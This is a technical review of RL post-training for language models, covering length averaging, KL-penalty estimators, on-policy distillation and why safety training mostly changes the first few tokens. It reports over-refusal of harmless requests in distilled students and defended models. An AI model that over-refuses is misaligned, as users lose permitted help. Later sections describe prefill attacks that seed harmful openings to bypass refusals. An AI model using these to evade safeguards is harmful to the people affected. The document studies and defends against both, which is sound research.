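LUSPO's 12-point gain on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is hard to reconcile with the advice in *Tricks or Traps?* to use response averaging for aligned models, but it fits the Qwen team's finding that dividing by length lowered accuracy in a model of the same size. One possible reason for the disagreement is the length limit, which was 32,768 tokens for LUSPO's text models and 8,192 in *Tricks or Traps?*. A low limit cuts off more long responses, which then usually count as wrong. That would widen the length gap between wrong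 and correct responses and make equal token weights noisier. Another possible reason is that the LUSPO experiments compare it with GSPO, whose clipping may make division by length more harmful than it is in GRPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the longer responses, which give the model more room to explore. But Nohara and colleagues trained models with various length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens per response. When trained with token averaging and no length penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens per response and scored 19.5 percent. As responses got longer, the most common answer among many samples was correct more often, but individual answers also differed from it more often.

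Most of these comparisons also stop after a fixed number of steps, so they cannot distinguish a rule that speeds up learning from one that leads to better performance in the end. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) addressed this with experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU hours. It found that the averaging rule mainly affects how efficiently training uses compute and hardly changes the level at which performance plateaus.

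## Penalties for departing from the reference model

The KL penalty compares two distributions over whole responses, but training code estimates it one token at a time. The estimate can have the right value on average and still have the wrong gradient.

### The chain rule and its gradient

Write $s_t$ for the prefix before token $t$, and $d_t$ for the log-ratio of the sampled token:

$$d_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

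The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its $d_t$. For a fixed prefix, the average of $d_t$ over the policy's choice of token is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, written $\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}(s_t)\Big].$$

The supervised loss splits in the same way, but its prefixes come from fixed demonstrations. Here the policy writes the prefixes, so a change in the policy also changes which prefixes the sum covers. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the gradient therefore has two parts:

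$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{j>t} d_j\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The gradient of the sequence-level divergence penalty has two parts. The first comes from differentiating each next-token divergence with its prefix held fixed. The second makes a token less likely if the text after it tends to diverge from the reference model more than average. Many implementations compute only the first part.

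Suppose the policy and the reference model both assign probability 0.5 to each of two possible first tokens, A and B. Their distributions over the rest of the sequence match after A and diverge by 1 nat after B. The total divergence is the probability of B times 1 nat, or 0.5 nats. A small increase in the score of B raises its probability by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ times that increase, so the true gradient of the total divergence with respect to this score is 0.25. The per-token gradient for the same score is 0 because the first-token distributions already match.

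Dropping the later term changes the policy that training converges to when a reward keeps it away from the reference model, although it doesn't move the minimum of the divergence itself, which is zero when the two models agree everywhere. In the earlier A/B example with rewards of 0 and 1, updates without the later term converge to a policy that chooses A with probability 0.293 instead of the optimal 0.265, because they don't account for the policy diverging more after A (0.51 nats) than after B (0.37 nats). This lowers reward minus penalty by only about 0.001.

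### Three estimators and two places to put them

An exact next-token divergence needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. Most training code uses only the sampled token and one of three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post. With $w_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, they are

$$k_1 = d_t, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} d_t^2, \qquad k_3 = w_t - 1 + d_t.$$

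Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens probability 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The exact divergence is 0.223 nats. $k_1$ is −0.47 for the first token and 0.92 for the second, while $k_3$ is 0.13 and 0.32. Both estimators average 0.223, but $k_3$ varies less and is never negative, which made it popular. $k_2$ averages 0.265, so it is biased.

The trainer can apply a per-token estimate of the divergence from the reference model through either the reward or the loss. It can subtract $\beta$ times the sum of the estimates over the response from the reward, treating them as constants, or add each estimate to its token's loss and differentiate it. The full gradient of the expected value requires both operations, because changing the parameters changes both the estimate for a given response and the probability of sampling that response.

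The table shows what each combination computes for on-policy samples. Reverse KL is the usual penalty, and forward KL is the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$.

| Estimator | In the reward | As a loss term |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Unbiased gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL | Zero on average, so it only adds noise |
| $k_2$ | Biased: penalises large log-ratios of either sign | Gradient of each next-token reverse KL, without the later term |
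| $k_3$ | Biased: the correct gradient minus that of each next-token forward KL | Gradient of each next-token forward KL, without the later term |

In the two-token example, the exact gradient for the first token's score is −0.35. Differentiating each estimator as a loss term gives an average gradient of −0.35 for $k_2$, −0.30 for $k_3$ and 0 for $k_1$. GRPO uses $k_3$ as a loss term. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any sequence-level divergence, because a sequence-level forward KL would use prefixes generated by the reference model.

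Putting $k_3$ in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. If the policy gives a token probability 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the penalty is 2.39 when the policy samples that token and 0.14 when it samples the only alternative. The penalty therefore lowers the token's probability, which should rise to match the reference model.

Putting $k_1$ or $k_3$ in both places recovers the full gradient, as does differentiating half the square of the whole response's log-ratio. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, modify $k_1$ and $k_3$ so that each has the right value and gradient at a fixed prefix, but these versions still leave out the later term. With stale samples, every combination in the table is biased.

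### Experiments with estimators and placement

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH problem set. With $k_1$ as a loss term, the model drifted furthest from the reference model for a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$. The $k_3$ loss and the correct per-token gradient produced similar curves of reward against divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the KL hardly mattered.

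In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the KL estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$, using each in the reward and as a loss term. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with on-policy samples, responses of up to 1,024 tokens and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. With $k_1$ as a loss term, training was unstable for some values of $\beta$ on both models. With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed for every value. The other two combinations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ as a loss term.

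| Model | Average relative gain, in-domain | Average relative gain, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions. In a shorter run with Qwen, using either estimator in both places also beat the $k_3$ loss.

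These results favour the unbiased gradient, but they do not isolate the effect of the later term, because replacing the $k_3$ loss also changes the direction of the KL at each token. The same $\beta$ may also constrain the policy more strongly in one method than in the other. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better scores, and the $k_3$ loss kept the forward KL lower, so its lower scores could come partly from a tighter constraint. On a code-reasoning task, Shah and colleagues got the best results with no penalty.

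The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned an arithmetic puzzle stably at three levels of delay with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Training was unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, with $k_3$ in the reward, and without a penalty.

### Restoring the later term in GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes it risky to put the penalty in the reward. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct. Their rewards then differ only in the penalty, and the division cancels $\beta$, so even a very small penalty produces full-sized advantages. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this placement made training collapse on all three models they tested. Shah and colleagues did not divide the advantage by the standard deviation in their on-policy tests, which may be why $k_1$ in the reward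 worked for them.

Yao and colleagues instead calculate the GRPO advantage $A$ from the correctness rewards alone, then give token $t$ the weight

$$A - \beta \sum_{j \ge t} d_j.$$

The sum includes the later term and needs no extra pass through either model. The table shows pass@16, the percentage of problems solved by at least one of 16 sampled answers, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty as a loss term | Later term restored |
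|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The gain is clear only for the largest model. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 5 and 9 points higher on the two AIME competitions with the ordinary loss term than with the new method. The measure also rewards variety among the 16 answers. On the largest model, the new method kept the policy's entropy higher, so accuracy on a single answer may have improved less.

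Zhang and Ba argue for leaving out the later term when a model reasons at length and the reward is reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and averaged accuracy over seven datasets. Ordinary GRPO reached 31.2 percent, and GRPO with a token-level penalty against a moving average of the policy's own past parameters reached 34.8 percent. WARP, an existing method that also uses a moving-average reference but with a sequence-level penalty, reached 10.6 percent. That is not far above the untrained model's 5.9 percent, so the WARP run may have failed for reasons other than the later term.

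Another of their results is better evidence about noise. They replaced the $k_3$ loss with a forward KL computed exactly for the reference model's 32 most likely tokens and estimated for the rest. Accuracy rose from 34.8 to 42.3 percent, although both versions have the same average gradient for on-policy samples. Reducing the noise of the per-token penalty therefore helped a great deal, without any change to the later term.

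### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for the same prefixes. The sequence-level objective is the reverse KL from student to teacher. This is the same KL penalty as before, with the teacher as the reference model and no other reward.

The usual implementation weights each sampled token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, which is $-d_t$. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the divergence at a fixed prefix, but generally a biased estimate of the gradient of the sequence-level divergence. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses $k_2$ as a loss term, which gives the same gradient on average.

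Tang and Munos provide the cleanest test of the later term. They distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH prompts, with four responses per gradient estimate. The correct per-token gradient reduced the sequence-level divergence, while the $k_3$ loss barely reduced it. Adding the later term reduced the divergence faster. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses lowered the noise and helped further, as did removing the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which contribute nothing on average. Tang and Munos measured only the divergence, so the experiment does not show whether the student's answers were better.

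Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, defend the per-token version on grounds of noise. They place the two versions at the ends of a scale by discounting later log-ratios:

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{\,j-t} d_j\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the per-token estimate, and setting $\gamma = 1$ includes the whole later term. The worst-case bounds on the variance of these estimates grow with $T^2$ and $T^4$ respectively, where $T$ is the response length. If the log-ratios vary independently, the gap is smaller but still large, because the sum over 10,000 tokens has 100 times the standard deviation of a single log-ratio. In a toy control problem, larger values of $\gamma$ generally gave noisier gradients, and with $\gamma = 1$ the policy drifted instead of moving consistently toward its target.

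The two findings are compatible if responses in the Llama experiment were short enough, and the variance reduction effective enough, that the benefit of the later term outweighed the noise it added. No experiment has yet varied response length while holding the models and the baseline fixed.

### Harm from the exact gradient

Noise is not the only problem. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show that the later term can slow training even when the gradient is exact. At each prefix $s$, the sequence-level gradient acts as if the teacher's probabilities were

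$$\bar\pi_T(a \mid s) \propto \pi_T(a \mid s)\, e^{-D(sa)},$$

where $D(sa)$ is the current divergence between student and teacher over everything after token $a$. In the first example of this section, the student would aim for B with probability 0.27 instead of 0.5. This target moves back to the teacher's own as the student learns the later text. Until then, the student favours tokens after which the two models already agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose them.

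Strauss and colleagues use a path of 15 binary choices as a test case. The teacher picks A with probability 0.9999 at every step, unless the first choice was B, in which case it picks at random from then on. A student that starts out choosing at random matches the teacher after B and diverges from it by about 55 nats after A. The teacher's preference for A at the first step is worth about 9 nats, so the sequence-level gradient pushes the student towards B. A small transformer trained on the sequence-level objective first gave B nearly all the probability and recovered only after it had learned the later steps. With per-token training, it learned the right path quickly. They prove that, in an idealised version, the sequence-level method needs a number of updates exponential in the square of the path length, whereas the per-token method needs slightly more than a linear number.

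The same mechanism made a student refuse harmless requests. Strauss and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the harmless requests, but the student trained with the sequence-level gradient refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they contain little text on which the two models' predictions can differ. Per-token training moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's on both harmful and harmless requests. The over-refusal also occurred with a Gemma student and teacher.

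The later term can also help. If a task has several valid solutions and the student's predictions for finishing one of them already match the teacher's, the sequence-level gradient steers the student to that solution. Per-token training would push the student toward the solution to which the teacher gives the most probability, even if that one is harder for the student to learn. Strauss and colleagues show this on an arithmetic task.

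### Weaknesses of the per-token signal

Per-token distillation does not directly penalize a token for leading to bad text. Fu and colleagues show a student repeating itself in a loop while the teacher assigns high probability to each repeated token, because repetitive text is likely to continue repeating. The sequence-level gradient has a related flaw, because it favours entering a loop where the two models' predictions match.

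Differences in how the models split text into tokens also distort the signal. If the student writes a marker as three tokens and the teacher normally splits it differently, the teacher gives the first token a low probability even though the text is correct. In Fu and colleagues' tests on five sets of mathematics problems, per-token distillation raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 28.2 to 36.4 percent, and ignoring the mismatched markers raised it to 40.7 percent. Comparing the models over the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the sampled one, gave a score of 41.7 percent, while the teacher scored 56.0 percent.

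The direction of the KL matters more when the student has to learn something new. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, the forward KL pushes up the token's score about 100 times as hard as the reverse KL does. Strauss and colleagues confirmed the effect by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use programming interfaces released after the model was. Forward KL worked well, alone or mixed equally with reverse KL, while reverse KL alone was much slower. They computed the divergences over the full vocabulary. A $k_3$ loss has the forward gradient only on average, and in the example above it would depend on the student sampling the token, which happens once in a thousand attempts. This may partly explain why the $k_3$ loss made so little progress in the Llama experiment.

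With several teachers, even the optimum depends on the later term. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the sequence-level target multiplies each token's weighted geometric mean of teacher probabilities by the sum of the same mean over all continuations. Suppose two equally weighted teachers both give A and B probability 0.5 and agree completely after A. After B, one gives the two possible endings probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is 1 after A and $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$ after B, so the sequence-level optimum picks B with probability $0.6/1.6 = 0.375$, while the per-token optimum picks it with probability 0.5.

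## Why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Safety training is meant to keep a model from giving harmful help anywhere in a response, but it mostly changes how the response begins. Once a response has started to comply with a harmful request, many trained models continue it much as they would have before safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

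### Measurements of depth

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, both with 7 billion parameters, with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another model and computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token distributions at every position in those answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. It shows how much training changed the model's behaviour after a harmful beginning. This differs from the KL penalty in training, which averages over the model's own responses, because the chat model would almost never write these answers itself.

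The opening also strongly affects base models. The base Llama model answered 68.6 percent of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1 percent when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A model can therefore appear safe if training only teaches it to open with a refusal.

Later behavioural tests confirm the pattern. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal rates fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent when the response already contained 25 tokens of harmful text, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found the same weakness across 50 open-weight models, and larger models were generally no more robust.

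Measurements of token probabilities are less consistent. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 later, so later predictions had changed too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the paper's staged version. The paper calls this deeper alignment, but suppression summed over all positions also roughly tripled, so suppression of the early tokens grew by at least as large a proportion.

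*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to harmful requests and low throughout responses to general ones. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment holds in selected models and settings, and that this evidence does not show that safety is only a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

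### Where the gradient of expected harm comes from

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Let $H(y)$ be the harm of a finished response, from 0 to 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected harm after the first $t$ tokens if the policy writes the rest. Token $t$ changes the expected harm by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, which is the token's advantage with harm in place of reward. Like advantages, these changes add up over the response:

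$$H(y) = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t.$$

By the REINFORCE formula, the gradient of expected harm is the average of $H(y)$ times the sum of the tokens' score functions. The score function of token $t$ is $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prefix before it. Substituting the sum for $H(y)$ produces a product $\Delta_j\, g_t$ for every pair of positions:

- If $j < t$, the prefix already determines $\Delta_j$. Since $g_t$ averages to zero after any prefix, so does the product.
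- If $j > t$, the text up to token $t$ determines $g_t$. The later change $\Delta_j$ averages to zero, because $h_t$ is already the average over everything that can follow.
- If $j = t$, the product can have a nonzero average.

The term with $h_0$ also averages to zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[H(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

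where the covariance is over the choice of token $t$. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the last position that can still affect harm the harm horizon. Later positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

Suppose a model's first token starts a refusal with probability 0.9 and starts to comply with probability 0.1. Every response that starts with a refusal has harm 0, and every response that starts to comply has harm 1. The gradient of expected harm with respect to the complying token's logit is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the gradient at every later position is zero. Training makes compliance rarer but does not change what the model writes once it starts to comply.

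Now suppose that, after starting to comply, the model stops complying at the second token with probability 0.02, and that stopping makes the response harmless. The gradient for the logit of stopping has size $0.1 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.002$, compared with 0.088 for the first token. It is small because the model rarely starts to comply and, when it does, rarely stops. It shrinks further as training makes compliance rarer. Young proves more generally that the size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that the token at that position explains.

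Because all positions share parameters, an update aimed at the first token also shifts later predictions. Young shows that shifts beyond the harm horizon are unrelated to harm. A trained model could therefore differ from its base model late in a harmful response without being more likely to recover, so the sustained divergence in *SAVeR$^2$* does not by itself show recovery. Bach and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B still gave harmful answers 90.1 percent of the time after a harmful opening. This fits the prediction that training need not make recovery more likely, but confirming it would require the base model's rate for comparison.

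### Explanations from optimisation

Young's formula describes reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use fixed responses, so the zero-gradient result does not directly apply to them.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose that the base model can already finish a refusal once it has the first few words. A later token that already has probability 0.99 therefore contributes almost no gradient. They assume that, after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. Under this assumption, they prove for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO that the gradient at each later position is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and that later predictions stay close to the base model's.

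The measurements support only a weaker version of this. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, every softmax satisfies their bound on how strongly probabilities respond to logits. A refusal can also contain hundreds of later tokens, whose smaller gradients may add up. The theorem limits the learning rate so tightly that no prediction, early or late, can move far.

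Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken at later positions because those tokens depend on longer chains of context. But in a transformer, the loss for each token passes back through the same number of layers at any position. Their evidence includes "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so such tokens exist wherever the two models differ, including where training has worked. Their existence therefore does not show that training was incomplete or that weak gradients were the cause.

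Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position in an experiment that deliberately undid a model's safety training. The loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens. This is consistent with the account of Lyu and colleagues, but the pattern may have been different during the original safety training.

Qi and colleagues also give a simpler explanation that assumes nothing about gradient size. In supervised fine-tuning, people who write demonstrations do not begin with harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with refusals almost never samples a harmful opening. Neither method shows the model how to recover from a harmful opening, and strong gradients on the later tokens of ordinary refusals would not teach it to. DPO is a partial exception because its rejected responses contain harmful text, which may explain why standard DPO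 suppressed later tokens in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. However, making harmful text less likely does not guarantee that a refusal replaces it.

### Whether the objective and the goal disagree

A model that reliably opens with a refusal does well on an objective that averages harm over its own responses. People usually also want the model to avoid continuing a harmful response once it has begun, because unusual sampling settings can produce a harmful opening by chance, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the text it continues from.

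Young concludes that shallow alignment is optimal under standard objectives, and that better optimisation cannot make it deep. This is true if nothing after the opening can change the harm, because the lookahead value is then the same for every next token and the exact next-token rule returns the reference model's probabilities. If later tokens can still reduce the harm, the conclusion does not hold, because the rule sets an optimal distribution after every prefix, however rare.

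In the second version of the example, let the reward be minus the harm, and let $e^{1/\beta} = 1000$. If the model in the example is also the reference model, the optimal policy turns back after a complying first token with probability

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98/1000} \approx 0.95.$$

The objective gives almost no reward for learning to turn back after starting to comply. The best policy that changes only the first token turns back just 2 percent of the time, but its reward minus KL penalty is only 0.0003 below the optimum, on a scale where a harmful response lowers the reward by 1. The difference is small because the objective weights each prefix by how often the policy reaches it. Without a KL penalty, any policy that never starts to comply is optimal, regardless of what it would do if it had started.

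This gap is a mismatch between the responses the objective averages over and the situations in which people want the model to be safe. The exact whole-response objective has the same gap, so the conversion to token-level updates did not create it.

### Training models to recover

The direct remedy is to add harmful prefixes to the training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of harmful requests met with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. When a response already began with 40 harmful tokens, the share of harmful continuations fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

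The protection is weaker later in the response. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a Gemma 2 model with recovery training would refuse after 500 tokens of harmful text. It refused 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3 percent for the same model without that training.

Lyu and colleagues found that recovery also depends on where the harmful text appears. Their method trains the model on refusals with harmful text at varied points, choosing the point where the model is most likely to continue that text. The table shows the percentage of harmful outputs from Llama-2-7B-Chat after 50 tokens of harmful text.

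| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text at varied points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery from the start | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Recovery from varied points | 11.0 | 3.4 |

Training Gemma 2 on varied points gave worse results when the harmful text came at the start (18.1 percent, compared with 13.5). Broader coverage can therefore reduce protection in the most common case.

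Young derives a recovery objective that adds a penalty for failing to start a refusal, averaged over harmful prefixes from a separate source. Beyond the harm horizon, the penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of starting a refusal. Adding 5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.02 to 0.75, but a probability of one in a million only to about 0.00015. Where the base model almost never starts a refusal, recovery therefore requires a large penalty and a large departure from the base model. Young also notes that refusing halfway through may sometimes be worse than finishing the answer and adding context.

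Reasoning models have the same weakness in their chains of thought. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the safety score of a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72 to 35 percent when it had to continue reasoning begun by a much less safe model. Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning in which some harmful prompts come with the start of an unsafe chain of thought and some harmless prompts with the start of an overcautious one. The model has to override the reasoning it is given to earn the reward, and the loss covers only the tokens that the model writes itself.

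Compared with ordinary DAPO training, RECAP improved safety by 12.3 percent on direct harmful requests and 21.0 percent on disguised ones, averaged over two models. It also made the models 7.8 percent more helpful on harmless requests that they might wrongly refuse, and preserved their mathematical ability. The share and length of the flawed beginnings control the trade-off between safety and excessive refusal. RECAP rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a reward for the reasoning.

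Bach and colleagues instead lower the logits of base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts while training on the outputs of an exaggerated version of the aligned model. The rate of harmful answers after a harmful opening fell from 90.1 to 14.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point. The most common base-favoured tokens were punctuation and formatting, so it is unclear why penalising them would make a model safer. Training on the exaggerated model's outputs may account for much of the gain.

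### Moving or repeating the safety decision

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short span determines the rest of the response, and train the model to make an explicit decision in that span. The model assesses the user's intent, writes whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision matches the conversation's known label and whether a reply follows. The KL divergence between the trained model and the original model peaks near the decision and then fades, so the change is still concentrated, but in a different place.

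Across five tests of conversations that lead up to a harmful request, this version raised the average share of safe answers from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but the rate of excessive refusal on the XSB test rose from 30.0 to 54.4 percent for Llama and from 15.6 to 56.8 percent for Qwen. The decision remains a single point of failure, because changing it can make the reply either safer or less safe.

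Developers also need to protect the early tokens when they adapt a model to a new task. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. With a stronger penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate was 3.2 percent and the summaries were almost as good. The same penalty reduced performance more on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4 percent with it and 41.7 percent without it.

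Zhang and colleagues' method repeats the safety check while the model writes, without changing the model's parameters. At regular intervals, the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at that point. The method stopped nearly all harmful responses, even after 2,500 tokens, and rarely stopped harmless ones. This means the models still represented the text as harmful while they continued it, which supports the caution in *EvalSafetyGap* against inferring too much from output probabilities. However, anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the check because it runs outside the model's parameters.
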